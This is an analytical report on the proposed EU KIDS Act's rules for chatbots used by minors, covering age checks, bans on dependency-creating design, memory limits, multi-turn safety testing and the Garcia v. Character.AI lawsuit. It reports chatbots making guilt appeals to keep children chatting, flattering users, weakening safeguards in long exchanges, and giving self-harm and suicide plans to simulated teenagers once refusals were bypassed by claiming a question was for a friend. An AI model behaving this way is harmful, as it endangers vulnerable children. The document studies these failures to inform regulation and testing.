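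Adults who refuse an age check would also get the version for minors by default. Peter Caddock, a lawyer writing in Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), warned that companies whose services are not aimed at children could face new obligations. Their cheapest option might be to offer everyone the child-safe version, but a company that makes its money from romantic chatbots for adults would probably rather pay for age checks.

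Chatbots would have to use some form of age assurance, while social networks would have to verify the age of new account holders. A senior EU official distinguished verification, which requires an exact age, from looser methods that infer age from behaviour or bank card details, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The Commission has an app that can confirm someone is old enough without revealing anything else about them.

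Giufrè (2026) reports in *Europe wants one rulebook for kids online. Who's helping write it?* that digital rights groups still worry that age checks could mean checking everyone. The app partly addresses this worry, because the chatbot company would learn only one fact. It doesn't help when a company guesses age from behaviour instead. A 16-year-old who writes like an adult could lose every protection in Article 14 without knowing it, and an adult mistaken for a child might have to prove their age.

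### Relationships that create dependency

Article 14(1)(a) would ban design features and system behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The word "likely" would let an authority act before any child had become dependent.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, Euractiv reports. The wording of Article 14 is narrower. It would still allow AI friends, including warm ones that a child becomes fond of, as long as the company avoided the kind of simulated relationship that is likely to make the child dependent.

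If a chatbot character congratulates a girl on passing an exam, that is ordinary encouragement, and it would be strange for a law to forbid it. If the character begs her not to log off because it needs her, it is simulating a relationship and using it to keep her there, which looks like a clear case. The case seems less clear if the character neither flatters nor begs, but mentions as she says goodnight that it has one more thing to tell her.

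In the experiments on goodbyes, this last tactic kept adults chatting longest. It might escape the rule on dependency because it doesn't rely on a simulated relationship, and even a quiz app could use it. However, Galissaire notes that the duties for chatbots also include measures against potentially addictive designs. If the Parliament wants to stop this tactic, it will need to make sure those measures cover it.

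Roeingh considers the cases between encouragement and begging the hardest problem in the proposal. Companions appeal to lonely teenagers because they are emotionally engaging. A provider would have to predict when that engagement is likely to become dependency, and researchers disagree about where dependency begins. It would also have to decide what counts as simulating a relationship.

This is a serious problem for a company that could be penalised for guessing wrong. It also makes an authority's job harder, because a well-funded company could bring in its own psychologist to say that the users are merely attached.

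Lawmakers could narrow the problem by naming specific companion behaviours, such as acting hurt when a child leaves or discouraging her from seeing friends. Article 9 of the KIDS Act takes this approach to social media and video platforms. It names designs that encourage compulsive use, including endless feeds, notifications that pull minors back, and mechanisms that make users return regularly or lose benefits. The Commission could also issue guidelines, as it did for Article 28 of the DSA. A list would miss some behaviours, and companies would look for tricks that are not on it. But the evidence for banning pleas to keep chatting at bedtime is already better than the evidence for any general measure of dependency, so it makes sense to start with the clear cases.

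Roeingh identifies another gap in Article 14, which doesn't expressly mention how companies train their models. Developers commonly train a language model to give answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with. The model can therefore become flattering and endlessly sympathetic even if no designer added a "friend" feature, and a company might then say that nobody designed the behaviour.

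The rule seems to meet that defence because it covers system behaviours as well as design features, so a company would be responsible for a chatbot that clings to children, whatever caused the behaviour. Leaving training out also lets each company choose its own remedy. A small app that rents its model from a larger company is a harder case. The app's maker may be able to add instructions and filters, but it can't retrain the model, and the larger company may have no duty under Article 14 if it doesn't offer the chatbot itself. An express duty on training would get closer to the source of the behaviour, but it would also mean prescribing how developers do a job that changes every few months.

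### What a chatbot may remember

Article 14(1)(b) would by default bar a chatbot from using information from a child's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it. The rule also covers the company's analysis of those conversations, so the company could not delete the transcript and keep a note that the child is anxious about her father.

Recital 32, in the proposal's explanatory introduction, gives two reasons for the rule: lasting memory lets a system collect sensitive information about a child, and it can reinforce harmful patterns in the child's conversations. The first reason would justify the rule even if memory were unrelated to dependency, since a companion chatbot may hold a more complete record of a teenager's fears than any adult does.

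The memory rule would probably reduce dependency less than its supporters hope. A chatbot with no memory of a child can still say "I missed you", and the child will still remember the chatbot. Removing memory would make the friendship less convincing, but it would not stop the chatbot from pleading with the child, so protection against dependency has to come mostly from the separate rule on simulated relationships.

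The clearest objection is that forgetting could endanger a suicidal child, which Roeingh calls the "memory paradox". The exception for safety answers this in principle, but the company would have to store what a child said before it could know whether it would need it. It would then be keeping the most sensitive disclosures of the most vulnerable children, which is the kind of collection Recital 32 warns about.

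A company could reduce this conflict by keeping safety information from the character. Its safety system might store a warning that the girl had mentioned suicide, use it to interpret her next message and offer her a crisis line. The character would have no access to the warning, so it could not use it to sound closer to her. If the company instead gave the character everything that might bear on safety, the exception could cover almost anything a lonely child confided, and the rule would have little effect.

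The memory rule would also make chatbots less useful for schoolwork. Because it applies to general chatbots, a 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT to practise French would have to explain again each week which verbs she gets wrong, even though remembering them carries little risk of emotional dependence. A rule that allowed memory for schoolwork but not for feelings would suit her better, but it would be hard to apply when a boy asks for help with his maths homework and then starts talking about his parents' divorce.

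"By default" suggests that someone may be able to turn memory on. If the child can do it with one tap, a companion chatbot could ask her to, so that it never forgets her. If only a parent can, the protection is stronger, but a 17-year-old may not want to ask his mother to let an AI remember what he says about his love life. Lawmakers also need to define when one conversation ends and another begins, because a company that shows the child a single, unbroken thread with a character could argue that there has only ever been one conversation.

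### Evaluating risks before and after release

Providers would have to evaluate a chatbot's risks before putting it on the market and continue to monitor them afterwards. The evaluation would be a natural place for the tests over weeks of conversation that Cifrová Ostrihoňová demands, but a duty to evaluate would not by itself require them. A company might check a few hundred short chats and consider that sufficient.

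Micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring but not from the first evaluation. The EU usually defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

The exemption would save start-ups money, and it has a precedent in the DSA, which exempts micro and small companies from Article 28. But it fits chatbots poorly, because a few dozen people can run a companion app with a very large number of users when a language model generates the replies. Such a company would have to predict before release whether its chatbot might make children dependent, but this rule would not require it to check afterwards whether it had. An exemption based on the number of young users would match the risk better. Lighter monitoring, such as an annual review of complaints, would also be better than none.

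The Future of Life Institute wants the protections to be "independently verified". The case for this is strongest for the first evaluation, because the company both runs the test and profits from a good result. An outside check would cost more and could delay a release, which would be hardest on small companies. But without one, an authority might not learn that an evaluation was careless until something had gone wrong.

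### Chatbots inside games and social media

Many children come across chatbots in apps they already use. Galissaire reports that 23% of 11- and 12-year-olds in the French survey said they regularly used generative AI inside social media, such as Snapchat's My AI, a larger share than regularly used AI companions.

The proposal has separate rules for a companion or general chatbot inside a social network, a video-sharing platform or a game. The service could not switch the chatbot on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and would have to make opting out easy. These are modest demands, and an authority could check most of them by opening the app, without having to decide what counts as dependency.

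The requirements would matter most for teenagers on social media. Children under 13 generally could not have an account on the social networks covered by the proposal, so in principle they would also lose access to the chatbots there. They could still come across a chatbot in a game, and some will get onto social media through an older sibling's account.

### Parents of children under 13

Under the proposal, a 12-year-old generally could not open a social media account, but could use a chatbot if a parent enabled access and controlled it with parental tools. Galissaire asks why a companion chatbot should be open to a child who is too young for Instagram. She accepts that the two products' different risks may justify the distinction, but she wants evidence for it.

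Her more practical objection is that many parents aren't ready for this job. In the French survey, only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in helping their children with generative AI, and 42% said they had none. Among parents whose children used it, 44% were not comfortable with that. Parents also can't set controls on an app they don't know their child uses. Galissaire thinks parental controls can be useful but wants companies to keep the main responsibility.

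Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made much the same argument when she presented the proposal. According to Euractiv, she said that parents can't compete with algorithms or keep up with them, and that they shouldn't have to. She was defending limits on technology companies in general, but her remark applies just as well to a parent deciding whether an AI companion is suitable for a ten-year-old.

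Parental tools would add to the company's duties, so a parent's consent would not excuse a bad design. If a father agrees to let his daughter use a chatbot, it still couldn't beg her to stay, and the company would still have to evaluate the risks. The tools would also allow for differences between families, since a dyslexic 11-year-old may get more from a patient homework helper than most children her age.

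That reply works only if the company knows she is 11. A girl who has convinced it that she is 14 will never see the parental tools, and it is probably harder to tell a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old by their behaviour than to tell a child from an adult. It also matters what parental control includes. Letting parents turn the chatbot off or limit its hours raises few problems, but letting them read every chat could endanger a child who is trying to tell someone that a parent is hurting her.

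### Who would enforce the rules

The proposal would rely on existing regulators rather than create a new one. Under Article 34, the authorities that enforce the DSA would oversee social media, video platforms, most games and app stores, while those that enforce the AI Act would oversee companions and general chatbots. These are mainly national authorities, with a role for the Commission and its AI Office in some cases. Galissaire says their existing powers to investigate and enforce would extend to the new duties.

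This saves time, but a single product could have several supervisors. If My AI urged a 14-year-old to come back to Snapchat, an AI Act authority could examine the chatbot's behaviour, while the Commission, which supervises Snapchat under the DSA, examined how the app promoted the chatbot. A data protection authority might look at what the chatbot had stored. Consumer law may also apply, and the Commission has proposed a Digital Fairness Act on unfair commercial practices online. Article 34 calls on the authorities to coordinate. Otherwise each could reasonably wait for another to act, and the company could receive conflicting instructions about the same feature.

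The AI Act, the DSA and the KIDS Act are separate laws with different fines. For most breaches of the AI Act, companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum under the DSA is 6% of turnover. A breach of Article 14 would be a breach of the KIDS Act, and the AI Act's fines wouldn't automatically apply to it just because the two laws share a supervisor.

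An order to change the product may matter more to a large company than the fine. If it is profitable for a chatbot to beg children to stay in a conversation, the company might accept a one-off fine as a cost of business, but an order to remove the behaviour would end the profit from it.

### From proposal to law

In early December 2026, the proposal was still near the start of the legislative process in the Parliament and the Council. The Commission had collected public feedback until 26 November and was due to summarise it for both institutions, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Either institution can still seek changes to any of the duties in Article 14.

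A special panel on child safety online had already recommended in July covering AI companions and some video games as well as social media, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The panel also wanted companies to have to prove that their services are safe for children. Protecting children online has broad support in the Parliament. MEPs passed a resolution on it in November 2025 by 483 votes to 82, with 86 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Protection of minors online* (2025). That resolution was non-binding, however, and agreeing on what a chatbot may remember is harder.

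Children's rights organisations mostly support the act, with reservations. Eurochild, a European network of such organisations, welcomed it in October as a "necessary step". In November it published an article by its member Børns Vilkår on the "attachment economy", the business of exploiting children's need for connection. The article called for stronger safeguards. Giufrè reports that some children's rights groups fear limits on access will cut young people off from information and from each other. That criticism is mainly about the social media age limits. Article 14 leaves chatbots available to children but changes how they behave, so a group could consistently support it while opposing the age limits.

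Technology companies have a reason to want one European law, even if they dislike parts of it, because they may otherwise face 27 national ones. On 19 November, trade associations urged the member states to put the KIDS Act ahead of national measures, in *Prioritise completing the EU KIDS Act over pursuit of national measures* from CCIA, which represents computer and communications companies. Companies that want the act finished can still argue for a narrower memory rule or looser age checks while the text can still change.

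The governments that will negotiate in the Council are under pressure to move faster. Austria sent a draft ban on social media for children under 14 to Brussels at the end of July. On 29 October the Commission cited the KIDS Act to extend the usual three-month wait to twelve months, so Austria can't adopt its ban before late July 2027, according to Giufrè. The Austrian vice-chancellor, Andreas Babler, replied that protecting children "does not deserve a delay". The extension didn't affect Greece and France because their review periods had ended before the Commission presented the act, and Greece adopted a ban for under-15s on 23 October.

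These national laws concern social media, but the Commission argues that national rules should wait wherever they overlap with the KIDS Act. A government that drafted its own law against clingy chatbots now could expect the same objection. If negotiations on the act are slow, children in that country would have to wait for both laws.

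## Testing chatbots over weeks and explaining their design

The risk evaluation in Article 14 could include both MEPs' demands, Cifrová Ostrihoňová's for testing over weeks and McNamara's for an explanation of design choices. But someone would first have to design a test that a company can run and define the explanation so that an outsider can check it.

### Why one good answer proves little

The simplest safety test consists of sending a chatbot one message, such as a request for an extreme diet, and grading the reply. This is cheap to run and catches chatbots that give dangerous information to anyone who asks. But a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After an hour of sympathising and agreeing with a child, it tends to continue that way rather than refuse.

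A child at risk may never send a message that sounds alarming by itself. Suppose a girl writes on Monday that she is tired of everything, on Wednesday that she has given her guitar to her cousin, and on Friday that she feels calmer. A chatbot could answer each message kindly, pass a test that scores each reply separately, and still miss the possibility that she is planning to end her life.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. Researchers have measured similar effects in other models. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), Guo, Yan and colleagues studied models that had first declined to choose an answer.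 When someone then suggested one, the models switched to it up to half the time, at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong.

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and Jiang (2026) tested three leading models in long mental health conversations. They argue that filters now catch most of the obviously dangerous words, and that the greater danger is a model that gradually oversteps its limits to comfort someone. Cifrová Ostrihoňová has a similar worry.

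A bill in the US Congress already includes a finding that extended conversations weaken chatbots' safeguards and make harmful replies to minors more likely. The evidence mostly supports this for a single sitting. But a chatbot's score can also fall because the simulated user asks for worse things on the third turn, even if the length of the conversation makes no difference. Three-turn tests also provide little evidence about what happens over six weeks.

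### What researchers found with child accounts

The best-known tests with child accounts come from the campaign group CCDH. For its 2025 study *Fake Friend*, the group set up ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. Kaun (2026), CCDH's head of public affairs, describes Bridget as depressed and suicidal, Sophie as fixated on losing weight, and Brad as keen to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers held two hours of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o model, working from a list of 20 questions.

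ChatGPT gave advice on how to self-harm "safely" after two minutes and wrote a suicide plan after 65. It took two minutes to produce a personalised plan for getting drunk and 20 to produce a dangerously restrictive diet. 43% of the prompts led to harmful responses. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could easily get round this by claiming the question was for a friend or a presentation.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and said it was safer. CCDH put the same questions to it, and the share of harmful responses rose to 53%. The share of responses that invited the user to continue rose much more, from 9% to 99%.

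In *Killer Apps* (2026), researchers posed as 13-year-olds in the US and Ireland and asked ten chatbots to help plan a violent attack. Eight helped in more than half of the tests. Claude, made by Anthropic, refused to answer most of the questions, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026). This contrast suggests that the companies whose chatbots helped could technically have built better safeguards.

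These are serious findings about what a 13-year-old could get from a chatbot in an afternoon, but they provide little evidence about change over time. The researchers were working through a list, so the 65 minutes before the suicide plan may only reflect when they reached that question, rather than how long it took to wear down a safeguard.

Bridget, Sophie and Brad also ask for harmful things, while the child in Cifrová Ostrihoňová's example asks for nothing and wants to go to bed. CCDH came closest to her concern when it counted the chatbots' invitations to continue. That count needs care, because it is sometimes right for a chatbot to invite a reply, for example by asking "Is there an adult in the house with you?"

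### Simulated children and teenagers

Newer tests use one language model to play the child and often another to mark the replies. This lets researchers run thousands of conversations and repeat them whenever a company changes its chatbot. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) simulated a child aged 7 to 11 who asks follow-up questions over five turns. Three people checked 100 of the simulated child's questions and judged 70% clearly childlike, 26% slightly off and 4% not childlike.

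For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), researchers ran 20-turn conversations between simulated vulnerable users and chatbots. A judge model marked whether each reply recognised the risk and whether it did something protective, such as encouraging human connection. The researchers chose 20 turns because most conversations in their pilot tests had converged by about the fifteenth. That length is reasonable for testing crisis replies, but it doesn't show how a chatbot responds when a child comes back after a day at school or a quarrel with a friend and has something new to say.

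*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project of the testing company Vals AI and Stanford University, is the most detailed of these tests. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, which the team expanded into 983 versions. The team ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, each up to 20 exchanges long. In about half, the chatbot also received a "teen-aware" prompt with the user's age range and instructions to put safety first, avoid emotional dependence and encourage support from trusted people.

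The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it. A chatbot failed a safety criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, so these figures are higher than the share of conversations that went wrong. The prompt helped far more with some dangers than with others:

| What the chatbot got wrong | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged or failed to address emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
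| Crossed a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Gave unsafe help on substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Failed to respond to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The prompt included explicit instructions to avoid dependence and romantic roleplay, and those failures fell sharply. It is harder for an instruction to make a model detect that a girl who gives away her guitar may be in danger.

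To separate the effect of the teenager's behaviour from that of the chat's length, Mock and colleagues also copied a conversation at a chosen moment and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. When the teenager declined outside help instead of accepting it, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt, but only 1.6 with it. When the teenager pushed back against a limit, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 points without the prompt and 9.9 with it.

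So a chatbot may protect a cooperative teenager better than one who refuses to talk to anybody else, although the second probably needs more protection. The study doesn't show what happens over weeks of use, and it leaves conversations in several languages to future work. No real teenager took part or checked whether the simulated ones sounded right.

### How to test a month of conversations

Cifrová Ostrihoňová asks how chatbots behave after weeks of use, which is easier to test than how those weeks affect a child. A company could run a program that chats as a 13-year-old, moves the clock forward a day and starts again, simulating a month of evenings in much less than a month. But the program doesn't come to trust the chatbot. To learn how trust develops, a company would have to follow real young users after release, with their consent and their parents'. It could not ethically assign children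 to a chatbot that it suspected of making them dependent.

The KIDS Act's memory rule would change what the test has to cover. Six weeks of earlier conversations can't make a chatbot more possessive if it keeps no memory of them. The child still changes over that time and may open with "It's me again, I missed you", but a tester can write that message on the first day. If someone can switch memory on, or if the child talks to the chatbot in one continuous conversation, the company would need to simulate weeks of use.

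Here is an illustrative example with an invented rate. Suppose that a chatbot makes a guilt appeal, such as "I'll be lonely without you", at 2% of goodbyes, and that each goodbye is independent of the others. A tester who says goodbye once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. For a child who says goodbye every day for 30 days, the chance of meeting at least one appeal is

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 0.45, or about 45%.

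The invented rate is not especially high. In the experiments on goodbyes described earlier, replies of this kind followed roughly 8% of goodbyes on five companion apps. At that rate, again assuming independence, the child's chance would be about 92%.

Independence is the doubtful part of the calculation, because a character that clings on Tuesday may be more likely to cling on Wednesday. The same average of 2% over a month could come about in very different ways:

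| Pattern behind the 2% average | Child's chance of at least one appeal in 30 days | Result of testing one goodbye on each new account |
|---|---|---|
| Every goodbye carries a 2% risk | 45% | 2% |
| On 2% of accounts the character appeals every time, and on the rest never | 2%, but those children hear it every night | 2% |
| No appeals for 20 days, then a 6% risk at each goodbye | 46% | Nothing |

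A test on new accounts would miss the last pattern and could not distinguish the other two. A company has to follow the same accounts through the month to see which pattern it has.

A test also needs enough goodbyes to catch rare behaviour. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs 149 independent goodbyes if it occurs in 2% of them, and about 3,000 if it occurs in one in a thousand. Thirty goodbyes from one simulated child may not count as thirty independent observations, so simulating many children is better than simulating a few for a very long time.

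The simulated children should differ in what they believe and want. One might know that the chatbot feels nothing, another might think it gets lonely, and a third might be trying to use it less. Their ages also matter, because a 12-year-old is too old for the simulated child of Arif and colleagues and too young for SAFE-Teen, yet Galissaire reports that some French children of that age already confide in AI.

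Some of the simulated children should be happy. *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*, from Tech Policy Press, describes how chatbot companies use automated systems to detect signs of a crisis. The systems may then show a hotline or pass the case to a human moderator. If every child in the test were desperate, a system that flagged every message would get a perfect score.

### Does it work in Slovak?

Existing tests only partly answer Cifrová Ostrihoňová's question to the Commission about languages. The accounts CCDH used for *Killer Apps* were in two mainly English-speaking countries. *JMedEthicBench* shows that safety can also weaken in Japanese, but a Japanese score alone can't show whether chatbots protect Japanese users less well than English speakers.

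A company could easily hide a gap between languages without meaning to. If it tests 10,000 goodbyes in proportion to its users, and one user in a hundred writes in Slovak, only 100 will be in Slovak. If 2% of Slovak goodbyes contain a guilt appeal, there is a 13% chance that none of those 100 will, and the company would then see no sign of a problem in Slovak. The overall average would barely change even if the true Slovak rate were double the English one.

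A tester would need about 1,140 independent goodbyes in each language to detect that doubling, from 2% to 4%, assuming the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. That is around 27,000 conversations for all 24 official EU languages, fewer than Mock and colleagues ran. Simulating whole months would require many more, but the computing is probably not the hardest part of the testing.

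Finding people to write and check the tests is harder. SAFE-Teen had 12 US clinicians to help write scenarios, refine the safety criteria and check the marking. A translated script would miss how a Slovak 14-year-old hints at self-harm in a text message, and a judge model that also missed the hint would pass the chatbot. A company could start with the languages it advertises in and have native speakers write the most dangerous scenarios first. Voice chats need separate tests, because speech recognition works less well for some languages and accents. FWO, the Flemish research foundation, warns that some children may get less detailed answers as a result.

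### What a company could explain, and to whom

Companies already publish some of what McNamara wants to know. OpenAI has published principles for users under 18, and Mock and colleagues based their teen-aware prompt on them. The researchers had to write their own prompt because many of those that companies use for children are proprietary. Better Internet for Kids reports that when CCDH presented its findings, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that they were constantly improving their safety features. This may well be true, but a parent can't learn from it what either company tested.

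A record of decisions would be more useful. Suppose that in March a company simulated 500 lonely 13-year-olds using its chatbot for a month, and found that the chatbot tried to make them feel guilty for leaving in 2% of goodbyes. A new instruction cut the rate to 0.1% but shortened the average session by four minutes, and the head of product rejected it in April. The record would include these results and the reason for the rejection, so an outsider could learn what the company knew, when it knew it and what it chose. It would also need to include the chatbot's instructions, the kinds of reply the company rewarded in training, and complaints since release.

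A regulator could see nearly all of this in confidence and ask for further tests. An independent auditor could rerun some of the conversations and compare the results with the company's. A court may also order a company to disclose evidence, but only once a family is suing. Most parents would get more from a half-page summary than from the full record. If it said "tested for up to 20 messages, in English, with simulated users aged 13 to 17", the mother of a Slovak 11-year-old would know that the chatbot had not been tested for a child like hers.

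Some of this will soon apply to ChatGPT. The DSA duties that begin in January 2027 also include independent audits and data access for vetted researchers, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Search Engine Journal adds that OpenAI will have to be audited at least once a year and respond to the auditor's recommendations.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but a child who talks to it about being lonely isn't searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission doesn't accept that, OpenAI's audit could thoroughly cover how ChatGPT selects news sources but leave out its conversations with a boy who confides in it every night. The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill unrelated to the EU proposal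 despite its name, would require child safety by design and independent audits of certain AI systems.

### Objections to explaining

Companies can object that their prompts and training methods are trade secrets. Some secrecy may also be safer, because a published list of phrases that trigger a crisis response would show teenagers which words to avoid. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold it from a regulator that must keep it confidential, and they hardly apply to test results. A company would reveal no valuable method by admitting that its chatbot missed half of the indirect signs of suicide risk. Outsiders can learn some of this by testing chatbots themselves, as the European consumer organisation BEUC did with Replika, Character.AI and My AI for *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). But they see only the replies,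 not the decisions behind them, which McNamara is asking about.

McNamara asks how people at the company tested for the risks and what they did about them. People choose the tests, the instructions and the release date, however unpredictable the model is. Another objection is that a model, not an employee, wrote "I'll be lonely without you", and its engineers may not know exactly why. That is a fair objection to a demand that a company explain every reply, but McNamara isn't asking for that.

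Engineers can sometimes learn more by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they reply. Mock and colleagues had a language model compare this reasoning with the replies. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning didn't mention the risk, 58% when it mentioned the risk but didn't include a plan for every step the situation required, and 14% when the plan was complete.

In a small share of cases, the model's written reasoning mentioned the risk but then skipped or postponed a step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. A company that finds this pattern could tell the model to return gently to the subject after a refusal. The written reasoning may leave out part of what shaped the reply, so it is more useful for finding possible fixes than for proving why the model replied as it did.

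The most serious difficulty is that the company tests its own chatbot. It chooses the simulated children, sets the pass mark and decides when to stop testing. Without lying, it could get a good result by simulating only a few hundred cheerful 17-year-olds who write in English. This strengthens the case for the independent verification that the Future of Life Institute wants. A regulator could ask for the test plan before the company runs it, which would make it harder to leave out tests that went badly. It could also have an outsider add simulated children that the company hasn't seen.

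### Would a good evaluation show that a chatbot is safe?

Suppose a company ran SAFE-Teen on its chatbot, added the teen-aware prompt, matched the study's average results and documented everything honestly. It could report that failures on emotional dependence had fallen from 54% to 15%. That would be a real improvement, but the chatbot would still miss about half the indirect signs of suicide risk. Even on dependence, 67% of the results would only partly meet the standard.

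The marking is imperfect too. In a check against clinicians, the judge model matched the majority on 91% of decisions, but most of these were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 decisions about the quality of a reply, agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Each result also applies only to the version that the company tested. Parents could not have learned from an evaluation of GPT-4o how GPT-5 would answer the same questions a few months later.

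Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) contrasts the rigorous testing of medical devices with the minimal oversight of information technology. The comparison supports stricter tests, but it also shows the limits of current ones. A conversation with a simulated teenager is closer to a laboratory experiment than to a clinical trial, because it involves no real person whose health could improve or worsen.

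McNamara asks for less than the duty to prove safety that the special panel on child safety recommended in July. A company could meet his demand by explaining that its tests had gone badly and that it had delayed the release. A duty to prove safety would also need a pass mark, and choosing one is uncomfortable. If a chatbot made a guilt appeal at one goodbye in a thousand, and a million children each said goodbye once a day for a month, about 30,000 of them would get at least one, again assuming independence. Lawmakers might tolerate that rate for guilt appeals, but they would surely want a much stricter limit for missed signs of suicide.

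## Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled on whether her claims could go ahead. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of US court records, Moen (2026) calls this the only substantive ruling so far in a case over harm from a chatbot. The parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether the chatbots contributed to Setzer's death.

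### Sewell Setzer's use of Character.AI

The following account comes from Garcia's complaint, as summarised in the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The judge had to treat her allegations as true at that stage, and no jury ever ruled on them.

Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, when its app store rating was 12 and over. He talked to several characters, including a supposed "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. One of them, based on Daenerys Targaryen, told him it loved him and asked him to stay faithful to it. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without this character and they both became depressed when they were apart.

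Setzer spent more time alone in his bedroom and left the school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about the app and thought social media was the cause. Setzer died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, shortly after exchanging messages with the Daenerys character.

If the complaint is accurate, he was emotionally dependent on the chatbot and not merely fond of it.

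In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, Garcia (2024) sued the app's developer Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet. Her son's father later joined the suit. Google was a defendant because the founders had developed an earlier chatbot model there. According to the complaint, Google refused to release that model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left to start their own company. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired them both.

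### What the judge decided in May 2025

The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. To decide such a request, a US judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers whether they could plausibly support a legal claim. Claims that survive go on to discovery, where each side must hand over evidence.

**Is the app a product?** In Florida, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if nobody proves that it was careless. The company argued that this rule didn't apply because Character.AI was a service. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected product liability claims over violent video games. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

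Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as characters with human mannerisms or the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within the app.

The line between expression and design is harder to draw for a chatbot than for Lyft. A character's request that a boy stay faithful is expression, but building characters that imitate jealous love is a design choice. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The company could have objected at trial that almost any complaint about words can be rephrased as a complaint about design.

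The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all the claims because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Judge Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech.

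The judge did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and the company could have raised its First Amendment argument again later. According to the Free Speech Center, the company's lawyers had warned that a ruling against them could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory" and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The comparison with older media has some force, but a chatbot, unlike a novelist, writes each line in reply to one particular child.

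**Did the company owe a duty of care?** The law doesn't usually make anyone responsible for preventing another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia accepted that the company never had physical custody of her son. However, Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this test, because she claimed that the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app.

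Conway didn't decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death, because Garcia only had to allege it plausibly. A jury would have had to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in his life. His decline followed his first use of the app, which supports Garcia's account, but unhappy teenagers also turn to chatbots for comfort.

The two sides would also have disputed the last messages, in which Garcia's son wrote of coming home to the character and it urged him to do so. Garcia sees this as encouragement to die. The company could have replied that the character was continuing a fantasy story and that the words contained nothing alarming. That reply would have been risky, because Garcia says her son had already told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, and a product may be defective if it misses the meaning of such a message after that warning.

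Conway also ruled on several other claims:

| Claim | What Garcia alleged | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | She would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers | Could proceed; she didn't have to show a history of heeding warnings |
| Deceptive practices | Characters insisted that they were real people, and some posed as therapists | Could proceed; she alleged that her son believed the characters were real |
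| Unjust enrichment | The defendants profited from his subscription and personal data | Could proceed; it was too early to say whether access to the app was a fair return |
| Google's involvement | Google supplied technology and computing power, and knew of the dangers | Could proceed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants' outrageous conduct caused her severe distress | Dismissed; the conduct was not outrageous enough in law, and it was directed at her son while she was not present |

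The deception claim depended on the boy's belief that the character was real. It would not help the child in Cifrová Ostrihoňová's example, who knows that the chatbot is a program. A defective design claim would fit that child's case better.

### How the case ended

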